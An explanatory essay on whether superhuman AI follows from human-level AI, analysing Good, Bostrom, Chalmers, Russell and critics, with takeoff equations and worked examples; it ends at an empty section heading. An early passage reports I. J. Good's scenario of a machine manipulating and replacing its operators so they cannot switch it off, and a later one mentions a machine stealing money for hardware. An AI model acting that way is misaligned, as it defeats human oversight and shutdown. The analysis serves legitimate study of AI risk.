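# Does superhuman AI follow from human-level AI? The arguments of Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell

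## What the arguments claim and what "human-level" means

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell are two of the best-known writers to argue that people may well build it and may not survive it. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, and set out his worries in *Human Compatible* (2019).

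Bostrom and Russell both expect AI to reach human level, meaning that it can do the intellectual work people can do, and then to exceed all humans. The step past human level is the inference that if human-level AI exists, AI that exceeds all humans will exist later. Critics say Bostrom and Russell assume this step when they should argue for it.

The step from human-level to superhuman AI matters because it affects whether people could stop a harmful machine. If the machine were no more capable than the people around it, they could hope to notice the harm and stop it, much as they do with one another. That hope weakens if the machine plans better than they do. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, takes from Bostrom a narrow "control problem", which is how people can stay in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent, and from Russell a wider one, which is how to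 make sure that AI turns out well for people. He adds that the argument for danger also assumes that great intelligence does not bring benevolence with it. So the step past human level supports the claim that people would be outmatched, but does not by itself show that catastrophe would follow.

The worry that machines will outstrip people and take control is older than Bostrom and Russell. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing also said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The timeline includes a 1970 passage by the statistician I. J. Good on why operators could not simply switch such a machine off. The machine could recommend who its operators should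 be, see that they were well paid, favour older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. This scenario requires the machine to be a better strategist than its operators.

### Good's argument of 1965

Good also wrote the paragraph that most later discussions start from. It comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and Müller quotes it whole. Line by line, it runs:

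1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

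Line 2 is hard to deny. Line 3 follows easily if "better" means better than anything people could design, but an explosion needs more than that: the machine has to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills the gap. In the reading that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives, the machine is a better designer than any human, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent one that humans can design. If humans designed the machine itself, then it can design something more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor. Line 4 still requires that each machine actually does what it is able to do, and that the gains do not shrink to almost nothing after a few rounds. "Unquestionably" is a strong word for that. (The proviso in line 5 tends to go missing. Chalmers's own quotation of the paragraph stops just before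 it.)

The larger difficulty is that line 1 defines the machine as far beyond every person, and the other lines are about what happens once it exists. Because Good's explosion starts only after machines have passed human level, someone could accept all five lines and still have no reason to think that a human-level machine will lead to one that surpasses people. Chalmers says much the same about the shortest version of his own argument, where he says the premise that AI will exceed the most intelligent human "needs independent support".

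Suppose we try to start the intelligence explosion with a machine that is only as good at designing machines as the best human designers. It can design what they can design, which so far is a machine at their own level. Nothing in Good's paragraph implies that the designers or the machine can go further. Perhaps they can, since engineers usually improve on a first working model, and a machine that worked faster than people, or ran as a thousand copies, would add to the effort. But these are new premises, and the case for the step from human-level to superhuman machines depends on them.

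In a 1959 report, which Muehlhauser quotes, Good starts the process from a machine that is "good enough", but he doesn't say how good that is. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued for the step on the basis of cost. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and he thought a further "small percentage increase in cost" would bring it to the level of the baby Newton and better. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

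The underlying claim is that the human range, the span of ability from an ordinary performer to the best human, is narrow compared with the distance from a lizard to a baby. If so, builders who match the ordinary performer need to spend little more to match the best. In an endnote he considers the objection that brains above a certain size might run into organisational problems that can't be solved, as firms and countries can, which would explain why people are not much more intelligent. He prefers other explanations. Human neurons may already be as small as they can get without too much noise in their signals, and a bigger head would make us top-heavy. A machine doesn't have to carry its brain in a head, so he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling at the level of uninspired work. This argument supports the right conclusion, but only weakly. It assumes that builders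 can buy intelligence by the unit, and it doesn't explain why the last few units would be cheap.

### An average person, the best in each field, or everyone

Human-level AI is no more clearly defined than the step from it to superhuman AI. Much recent writing uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says in its briefing *AGI* that the term commonly means a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but warns that definitions vary. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue. A 1997 definition required systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. *Levels of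 AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) argues that AGI doesn't need to resemble the brain, since the neural networks behind modern AI perform well without learning as humans do. If the test is performance instead, a definition has to specify which humans the AI is compared with.

One reading of "human-level" is the level of an average person. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and a commenter in the online discussion *Taboo human level intelligence* had always taken the phrase to mean the median or perhaps the mean. This is a modest bar in any specialised field, since the average person cannot referee a mathematics paper or design an AI system. A machine that matched average people at everything, and had no more aptitude for training, could not do the work that Good's line 2 describes.

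A higher standard is the best person in each field, and here something odd happens. Write a(p, f) for the ability of person p in field f, and m(f) for the ability of the machine. The machine meets the standard when

m(f) ≥ a(p, f) for every person p and every field f.

A machine that matches the best human in every field is at least as good as everyone at everything, and it is better than each person in every field where that person falls short of the best. For any real person, that is nearly every field. The world's best chess player, for example, is not also the best tax lawyer and the best organic chemist. So a machine that has only just reached human level in this sense already exceeds each individual human, without an intelligence explosion or any further progress. This argument compares abilities within each field, so it does not need a single scale of intelligence that combines them.

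An AI that met a lower standard for "human-level" would also surpass humans at some skills. Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, others will be far past human level by the time the slowest reaches it. A human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic. AI Impacts (2014), the reference site Grace was writing for, concludes that the first human-level system will probably be superhuman in practice. This conclusion is safest when applied to one field at a time. Being superhuman in a field means being better than the best human in it, which doesn't imply any ability in other fields, as with chess programs that can only play chess.

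A machine that matches the best person in every field would exceed any individual in breadth, but that doesn't settle whether human-level AI leads to superhuman AI. The machine would not have to do anything in any single field that the best person in that field could not do. People also achieve more together than any of them could alone. Mathematicians divide problems among themselves, check one another's proofs and build on earlier work, so one machine as good as the best living mathematician would not match the output of the whole profession.

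Bostrom's early definition deliberately leaves out the collective standard. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes "the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He says that companies and the scientific community don't qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This is a reasonable definition, but it fits less well with the worry about control. A government could defeat a machine that is smarter than each of its members, and those trying to control a dangerous machine would presumably be governments, companies and laboratories, with other machines to help them.

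Whether a human-level AI would lose to humanity as a whole depends partly on what it costs to run. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost from AI that can do so at the cost of a human, and asks whether a system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run should count as human-level. One system at that price would have little practical effect, except perhaps as a very good adviser. If the price fell to a human salary, its owner could run as many copies as a large company has staff, which would change the comparison with humanity considerably.

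### Where versions of the step differ

Two people who say "AI will surpass us" may therefore be making different claims. Most of the differences concern whose level the machine has to exceed, in how many fields, by how much, and how soon after human-level AI.

| End point | Whose level? | How many fields? | By how much? | How soon after human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Any individual | All | Far | No answer, since the argument starts here |
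| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter | "Soon" |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | Any margin | Within decades |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | As far as that human is beyond a mouse | Within decades of AI+ |

The number of fields in which a machine must excel matters. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) reads Good's definition strictly, as requiring a machine to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain. On that reading, a machine that fell short in just one field, such as literary translation, would not count as ultraintelligent. Bostrom's "practically every" allows a few exceptions. Arguments about catastrophe could probably allow many more, because a machine that was superhuman at strategy, persuasion and breaking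 into computers would be alarming even if it translated poetry badly. AI Impacts similarly warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically meets the definition.

Bostrom and Chalmers differ on whether speed counts when measuring how far a machine exceeds human level. Bostrom uses "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, his 2014 book distinguishes speed superintelligence from a collective form, made of many smaller intellects, and a quality form, which can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Chalmers stipulates that more speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as more intelligence. If a human-equivalent mind were moved to a computer a thousand times faster, the two could agree on all the facts, yet Bostrom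 could say that it had passed human level in one sense while Chalmers would say that it had not.

The claim also comes in three strengths. The weakest is that AI exceeding all humans is possible. A stronger claim is that it will follow eventually, if human-level AI exists and research continues. The strongest is that it will follow soon, within years or a few decades of human-level AI. Each claim implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. For example, Good's remark about top-heavy skulls, in which he traces some of our limits to the body, is a decent reason to think that minds better than ours are possible. But it doesn't show that anyone will find out how to build such a mind, or will want to. Chalmers limits his conclusion to cases with no "defeaters", his word for disasters, lack of inclination and active prevention. Bostrom grants that strong political forces might oppose development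 beyond human level, though he doubts that they would win.

Arguments for urgency depend on the claim that superintelligence would arrive soon after human-level AI. Müller notes that the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence depends to a significant extent on how quickly it arrives, and a society with a century between human-level AI and superintelligence could learn from its mistakes in a way that a society with two years could not. The claim is easy to confuse with a prediction of the year in which such machines will arrive. Good guessed in 1962 that his machines would arrive in 1978, and according to Chalmers, he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 in his 1965 paper. Both dates passed without one. That counts against Good as a forecaster of when AI would arrive, but it is very weak evidence about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, because human-level AI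 had not arrived by those dates either.

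## Bostrom's argument in 1998 and 2014

### Four reasons for "soon"

One section of Bostrom's 1998 paper is headed "Once there is human-level AI there will soon be superintelligence". It gives four reasons for this claim, each in a short paragraph.

Bostrom begins with a feedback loop in which AIs would help people build better AIs, which would then help build even better ones. This resembles Good's argument but requires less of the machine, which only has to help. A machine no better than its designers may be unable to outdo them, but it still increases how much work they can do. The size of that increase matters a great deal, and the paper doesn't estimate it.

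The argument from hardware does not depend on progress in software. Bostrom describes Moore's law, a long-running trend in computer chips, as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months. If the trend continues after the first human-level AI, the same program runs twice as fast after 18 months, four times as fast after three years and eight times as fast after four and a half, when it can do in one year the thinking that would first have taken it eight.

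Bostrom calls such a machine only a "weak" superintelligence, and it doesn't meet his own definition, because it is faster than a human brain but no smarter. Speed helps most with work that anyone could finish given time, such as checking a long calculation, and less with work where the hard part is having the idea. If the machine starts out as capable as an average person, a year of its work equals eight years of an average person's, and most people would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem even in eighty years. A machine that starts out as capable as the best mathematician would gain much more from the same upgrade.

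The argument also needs Moore's law to hold after human-level AI arrives, whenever that is. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom says that the law probably has little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or until about 2012. In a postscript of 2000, he noted that IBM's next big supercomputer would get its power from many processors working in parallel, not from much faster ones, and he proposed reading Moore's law as a claim about how much computing a given sum of money buys. If that money buys more processors instead of faster ones, an owner can run more copies of a machine, but a single copy speeds up only if its work can be divided into parts that run in parallel.

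Bostrom also expects the value of further improvements to "skyrocket" once AI reaches human level, and funding to rise with it. The rise in funding seems likely, but more funding does not always speed up progress. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, tested this link in her notes for one session, *Superintelligence 6*, using renewable energy, which she chose before she had seen the figures. Funding in rich countries jumped in the early 1980s, after the oil crisis of 1979, but she found surprisingly little relation between funding and several measures of technical progress. A single, quickly checked example is weak evidence, but it does show that the link from funding to progress needs to be supported.

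The last reason applies only to software. If one AI becomes eminent in some field, its owners can copy its program or network weights to other machines, which then have the same skill without any training. Human skill can't be copied this way, so each new surgeon has to start from the beginning. Bostrom adds that combining the best parts of several AIs into one would depend on how far their builders had used standard modules. If they had, copying could turn a collection of specialists into one machine that matches the best person in every field, and so exceeds each individual human in nearly every field. But copying only spreads existing skills, so it can't produce a machine that is better in any field than the best one already there.

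Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than the heading. He predicts that superintelligence will be "technologically feasible" not long after human-level AI. Whether people would choose to build it is a separate question, and he argues that they would, because each step toward it is profitable and armed forces want it too. He does not specify how long "soon" is.

Bostrom added a postscript in 2008. The paper had outlined the case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century, and some readers had evidently taken that for a forecast. He wrote that, all things considered, he would put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He was not withdrawing his claim that superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Even someone certain of that claim could give a low figure if they doubted that human-level AI would arrive in time.

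### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares AI progress to a train journey. Human-level AI is a station called Humanville, superhuman AI is the next stop a short way down the line, and the train "is likely to swoosh right by" Humanville. A few lines later he calls superintelligence the "corollary" of human-level AI, which the founders of the field had failed to see. He opens Chapter 4, on the speed of the transition between the two, by assuming that machines will eventually far exceed biology in general intelligence.

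These passages give some support to the critics who say that Bostrom assumes the step from human-level to superhuman AI. Chapter 4 is about how soon that step would happen. The support for the claim that it would happen at all is in chapter 3, which discusses what digital minds could be like.

(Trains also have drivers. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an earlier session of Grace's series, asked why this one couldn't stop at Humanville. Builders could put the machine's program into fixed circuits that it had no means of rewriting, and leave out any radio link. That would prevent a machine from editing itself. It would not prevent people from designing a better circuit, or from asking the machine to design one, and Bostrom counts designing a successor as self-improvement. So the train stops only if the people who could build the next machine decide not to.)

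Chapter 3 describes three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but faster by "multiple orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold. Bostrom estimates that at ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in a few hours. The machine in his 1998 argument would not qualify, because it is only eight times faster than a human. On the trend he used then, a hundredfold gain takes about ten years.

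A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present-day individual or group across many very general domains. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. In 1998 Bostrom did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, because it is not an intellect, but in 2014 he counts MegaEarth's loosely organised civilisation as one. This broader definition makes the step from human-level to superhuman AI easier, since anyone who can afford the computers can turn one human-level program into a large workforce.

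Quality superintelligence is the hardest of these to define. Bostrom describes it as at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", with a lead over us at least as great as our lead over elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He points out that some people cannot recognise a simple tune although their minds work normally in most other ways. Ordinary abilities such as recognising a tune therefore seem to depend on special circuits in the brain, and other circuits may be possible for talents that no human has. This is a reasonable argument that such minds are possible, but it doesn't show how to build one.

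Bostrom argues that any of these forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so the step to superhuman AI can start with just one of them. He also thinks they are not interchangeable. An office full of hack writers could not have produced *In Search of Lost Time*, and some scientific problems may likewise be beyond any number of ordinary minds.

### The advantages of digital minds

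The support for "eventually" comes mostly from a list of ways in which computers differ from brains. Bostrom gives these figures for the hardware:

| | Human brain | Digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the basic elements | About 200 cycles a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of internal signals | At most 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second |
| Largest volume with a 10-millisecond round trip for signals | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet |
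| Number of elements | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons | Enough to fill a warehouse, or more |
| Long-term memory | About a billion bits, on one estimate | Roughly a hundred times as much in a cheap phone |

The first row shows a ratio of ten million, but a machine would not think ten million times as fast, because a brain makes up for slow parts by running a vast number of them at once. Bostrom judged in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers. The third row also matters less than it appears to. Its 0.11 cubic metres is 110 litres, while a human brain fills less than a litre and a half, because the size of the skull and the brain's energy needs limit its growth long before slow signals would. A computer does not face either limit in the same form, though its electricity costs money.

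On the software side, programmers can edit a digital mind and test the result, for instance by adding neurons to one region of a simulated brain. They can also make as many copies as they have computers to run them. Copies with the same goal avoid the quarrels and divided loyalties of a human organisation, and a billion of them could share their knowledge every hour. A digital mind could also have dedicated machinery for programming or engineering, like the machinery in the human brain that does the enormous amount of computation needed for vision without effort on our part.

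The first human-level program would have some of these advantages immediately. It wouldn't get tired, and its owner could copy it the same day. Others are only opportunities. Being able to edit a mind is useful to someone who knows which edits would improve it, and a human-level machine may not know that any better than its builders do. The list is a strong argument that minds better than ours are possible. It is also a fairly strong argument that they would follow eventually, because it would be odd if none of these opportunities produced improvements, but it includes almost nothing about how long that would take.

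### Takeoff and crossover

Bostrom calls the rise from human level to superintelligence the "takeoff" and measures it against fixed levels of ability. It starts at the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult with the tools and information available in developed countries in 2014. The civilisation baseline is higher, and is the combined ability of all humanity at that time. The takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, far above the civilisation baseline. This endpoint is more demanding than the one Bostrom used in 1998, when a machine only had to outperform the best individual human brains.

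A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. During a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties and train experts. During a moderate one they would have to rely on existing institutions, and during a fast one on whatever they had prepared in advance. Bostrom considers a slow takeoff improbable, though he grants that no change of this size has ever happened at moderate or fast speed.

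His main reason is the crossover, the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Before the crossover, feedback is weak. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, a gain nobody would notice. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts and did most of their work, a 10% improvement would make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to matter.

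Any one project might not get that far. A commenter in the same discussion points out that even very fast growth does not imply a crossover, because the rest of the world is growing too. If several AI projects are improving at once, each may still get most of its ideas, chips and software from the others. This is a stronger objection to the idea of a single dominant machine than to the idea that AI will pass human level, because AI systems across the industry could still be doing most of the work of improving one another.

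Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked several groups of experts how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI, which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The combined answer, which Bostrom's book also reports, was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited AI researchers gave 5% and 50%.

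Most respondents accepted the step from human-level to superhuman AI, but expected it to take decades. They thought a fast takeoff unlikely, and the most-cited researchers gave even odds that superintelligence would take more than thirty years to follow or never come. Bostrom gives a higher probability to superintelligence arriving relatively soon. He also warns that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. Neither set of numbers is strong evidence, since nobody in the survey had seen a human-level machine.

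### The equation

To analyse the speed of a takeoff, Bostrom divides it into two factors. Optimization power is the skilled effort that people or machines apply to making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence costs. With I for intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, the rate at which intelligence rises is

dI/dt = O/R.

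This is true more or less by definition. If a system gets ten units of effort a month, and each unit of intelligence takes five units of effort, it gains two units of intelligence a month. The outcome depends on how O and R change as the system improves.

Suppose that the system does all the work of improving itself, and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence. Suppose also that recalcitrance is proportional to I^b. If b is zero, each unit of intelligence costs the same as the last. If b is positive the units get more expensive as the system improves, and if b is negative they get cheaper. The equation becomes

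dI/dt = k I^(1−b),

where k is a constant that sets the overall pace. When b is not zero, the solution from a starting level I₀ is

I(t) = (I₀^b + bkt)^(1/b),

and when b is zero it is I₀e^(kt). In the table below, I₀ and k are both 1, so that one unit of time is how long the system would take to double if it kept to its starting pace.

| b | Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of growth | Solution | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
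|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Falls in proportion | I² | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 0 | Stays constant | I | e^t | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 1 | Rises in proportion | 1 | 1 + t | 1 | 999 |
| 2 | Rises with the square | 1/I | √(1 + 2t) | 1.5 | About 500,000 |

With b = −1, intelligence becomes infinite at time 1. With b = 0 it grows exponentially, with b = 1 linearly, and with b = 2 as a square root, at a rate that keeps falling.

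If the unit of time is a year, the first doubling takes between six and eighteen months in every row. Growing a thousandfold takes a year in the top row and half a million years in the bottom one. So b has little effect on whether a machine soon gets somewhat beyond its starting point, but it almost entirely determines whether the machine soon gets enormously far beyond it. It would be hard to tell from the first doubling alone which row applies.

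All four curves eventually pass any fixed level, including that of the best human. This holds for other patterns of recalcitrance too. The time to get from I₀ to a level L is the sum of R/O over all the small steps between them, and that sum is finite as long as recalcitrance stays finite and effort continues. Rising recalcitrance therefore delays the move from human-level to superhuman AI. If effort continues, only a ceiling at or below the level of the best human, which no amount of effort can get past, would prevent it.

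The advantages of digital hardware support Bostrom's conclusion better than his equation does. Skull size and slow neurons might explain a ceiling near human level for brains, but not for computers. Some limits could apply to every kind of mind, such as problems too hard for any feasible computation, but it would be a coincidence if they fell exactly at human level. However, the conclusion that superhuman AI will eventually follow is not very informative if "eventually" can mean half a million years.

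Another difficulty with the equation is that nobody knows what a unit of intelligence is. A comment in *Superintelligence 6* asks whether one computer is twice as smart as another if it computes twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount if it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. The value of b depends on the answer. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a scale where each unit stands for a doubling on the first. Bostrom accepts that the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone says how to measure its terms.

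### Bostrom's worked example

The book nevertheless works through a numerical case, and the case shows how much the assumptions matter. Before the crossover, people outside the system apply a constant effort, c. The system doubles in capacity every 18 months, which Bostrom takes to be roughly what Moore's law and better software had been achieving. Steady doubling under constant effort is possible only if each further unit of intelligence gets cheaper, so he sets R = 1/I. This gives

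dI/dt = cI, with c = (ln 2)/18, or about 0.0385 a month.

The system then adds effort of its own, equal to its intelligence, which brings the total to c + I. The crossover comes when the two contributions are equal, at I = c. From there on

dI/dt = (c + I)I,

and if t counts the months since the crossover, the solution is

I(t) = c × 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)).

The system's intelligence doubles after about 7.5 months, when 2^(t/18) reaches 4/3. The next doubling takes less than five months. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.97 months, and at 18 months the denominator reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. The book gives the same figures, except that it puts the thousandfold rise at 17.9 months. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites them in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to show how strong Bostrom's assumptions about growth are.

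Most of the speed comes from the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. If it stays constant from the crossover and nothing else changes, the first doubling takes 10.5 months, which is not much longer, but the thousandfold rise takes over 13 years. If recalcitrance starts to rise in proportion to intelligence, the first doubling takes about 15 months and the thousandfold rise about 2,100 years.

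Bostrom says that the pattern would break down before intelligence became infinite, as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner. In a 2026 essay on the mathematics of such models, the philosopher Toby Ord found a problem that arises earlier. The equation describes smooth growth, whereas AI improves in rounds, as one system helps to build the next. If every round takes the same length of time, growth can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the gain from each round, because only a limited number of rounds fit in before it. If each round takes six months, for example, only three fit into Bostrom's eighteen months. His example works only if the rounds keep shrinking towards zero length, and by the tenth doubling the system has to double in less than a day. That might be possible for changes to a running program, but not if each new system needed months of training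 or a new generation of chips.

### Thorstad on the historical record

Thorstad's most specific complaint is that Bostrom misreads history. Thorstad disputes the example's assumptions that the intelligence of computers had been doubling every 18 months and that the effort behind the doubling had stayed constant. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. The effort also increased, with the research needed to double hardware capacity rising eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that on Bostrom's own model this would not give even exponential growth.

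The eighteenfold figure weakens the argument less than he suggests. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed to add one unit of capacity, not to double capacity, and later doublings add far more units. If capacity is measured in transistors and their number doubled every two years, capacity rose about three million times between 1971 and 2014 while effort rose 18 times. The effort needed to add each transistor's worth of capacity therefore fell by a factor of more than 160,000. In the table's terms, b was about −0.8, which still leads to infinite growth in a finite time.

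The complaint about measurement is much more serious. Thorstad cites findings that exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly steady gains in performance on tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. If intelligence is more like a chess rating than a count of transistors, then progress was steady while effort rose eighteenfold, so each unit of intelligence took eighteen times as much effort at the end as at the start. Recalcitrance therefore rose on this scale, though it fell sharply on the transistor scale. Bostrom's example depends on the transistor scale, and it also assumes that a machine with twice the capacity can do twice as much useful research, which is hard to believe if capacity only means transistors.

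Bostrom offers the example "for illustration only", and his wider argument doesn't need recalcitrance to fall. He thinks optimization power would rise anyway, because people would put more money and staff into a project that had reached human level and the system would later add its own work. That could produce a fast or moderate takeoff even if recalcitrance were constant or rising slightly. This is a fair reply, but it depends on how much the effort would rise, and he has no figure for that. As *Superintelligence 6* observes, the effort behind all sorts of projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world.

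Thorstad also limits his criticism to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI, with each system better at it than the last) quickly makes machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond what is already known. Someone could agree with everything he says about Bostrom and still expect AI to pass the best humans within a few years of matching them.

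### Would improvement get easier at human level?

Bostrom also gives reasons to think that recalcitrance would be low just when a machine reached human level. One concerns whole brain emulation, a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain. The difficult part would come before human level, since making the first emulation would require enormous advances in scanning. Improving it once it was running would be easier, because that would be a matter of software, and programmers could look for shortcuts in the code or scan the brains of people with other talents.

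Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, as they do with most new technologies, but he sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom more or less concedes this when he says that recalcitrance might rise again after programmers had made the obvious efficiency gains. However, brain emulation is an unusually good example of how the step from human-level to superhuman AI could be small. If an emulation runs at all, it should run faster on a faster computer, and its owner can copy it.

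For other kinds of AI, Bostrom suggests that a single missing insight might block progress. Once somebody found it, the system could jump from below human level to far above it. Thorstad replies that this only restates the hope that an explosion will happen and gives no evidence that one is likely. *Superintelligence 6* includes a similar complaint, that the same could be said of any project and that breakthroughs on this scale seem to be rare.

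A more intricate suggestion involves a system with two parts, one that uses special methods for particular problems and one that reasons in general. The system uses whichever part gives the better answer. While the general part is weaker, improving it doesn't change the results. Once it overtakes the special methods, the whole system improves at the general part's pace. An observer would see what looked like a sudden takeoff, even though the general part had not sped up. How soon it passed the best humans would depend on how fast it had already been improving.

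Bostrom also borrows a point from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost in the same place, although people think of them as the two ends. An AI that improved at a steady rate would therefore seem stupid for a long time and then cross the human range in perhaps a month. As with Good's lizard and baby, the conclusion depends on whether a small gap on that scale would also take engineers little work to close. Einstein's brain was built to much the same plan as anyone else's, which suggests that the gap is small in some sense, but we can't infer from this how much work it would take to turn a machine with ordinary ability into one with his.

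### Spare hardware and unread libraries

Bostrom's most fully developed reasons concern unused resources. If human-level software first runs on a modest computer, its owners can buy more computers. A program that runs on a PC could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars. He calls this a hardware overhang. There might also be a content overhang, consisting of everything people have written down. He imagines a system that understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of a computer. It knows far less than an adult but thinks much faster, so overall it solves problems about as well as a person. Within a few weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress and is at least weakly superintelligent.

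Thorstad doubts that reading a library would do so much, because humanity already has the Library of Congress and it has "only taken us so far". That is a good answer if the machine has to outdo humanity as a whole, but a weaker one if it has to outdo individuals, none of whom has read more than a tiny part of the collection. A reader who remembered all of it might notice that a result in one field solves a problem in another, a connection no specialist could have seen.

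The discussion of *Superintelligence 6* produced a more damaging objection. A human-level machine that could read at great speed would already have read most of the internet, because its developers would presumably have used the internet to get it to human level. Similarly, if computers are cheap and can make up for weaknesses in software, a sensible project will already be using a lot of them. Overhangs would be huge if human-level AI appeared without any earlier development, but people who are struggling to reach human level will take any improvement they can get. The gains from overhangs also come only once.

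The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2014, because developers train large language models on vast amounts of text from the start. Bostrom recognized part of the problem, writing that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply scale up.

Some participants in the reading group replied that a weaker system might be unable to use the resources at all. If it can't understand what it reads, it gets nothing from the library until it can, and then it gets the whole benefit at once. This is possible, but it assumes a sudden jump in understanding, and the overhang was supposed to explain the sudden jump. Another reply was that a human-level machine could earn or steal the money for more hardware. That would matter much more for a few people working in a basement than for a project with a government's budget, which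 could have bought the hardware already.

The best reply is that human-level AI would already be superhuman overall, even without a sudden rise in ability. If developers had used all the hardware and text they could find, and the quality of the machine's thinking was the last thing to reach human level, the machine would already have superhuman speed, memory and knowledge. It would therefore exceed people in overall ability on the day it arrived. This reply requires "human-level" to mean at least as good as a person in every component of thought. It fails if the term means as good as a person overall, because the machine's speed and knowledge may then only make up for its poorer thinking. A well-funded project that reached human level in this second sense would have little unused hardware or text left, so any further quick gains would have to come from new research, including whatever the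 machine could do itself.

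## Russell's argument in Human Compatible

Bostrom's case depends heavily on how fast a machine would improve after reaching human level, which Russell (2019) discusses much less in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell asks what a machine with general intelligence could do, and most of his answer, on pages 93 to 98, is about scale. The machine could run as many copies of itself as it needed, read every book and operate thousands of robots.

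Before those pages, Russell surveys what AI still lacked in 2019. He names four abilities: understanding language with common sense, building new concepts on old ones, inventing useful high-level actions, and managing its own thinking. He believed that even the world's leading AI researchers, working as one team with unlimited resources, would have failed to build a human-level system from the ideas they had. So he supposes that somebody has made the missing breakthroughs and asks what the resulting machine could do.

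### From "any human" to "superhuman"

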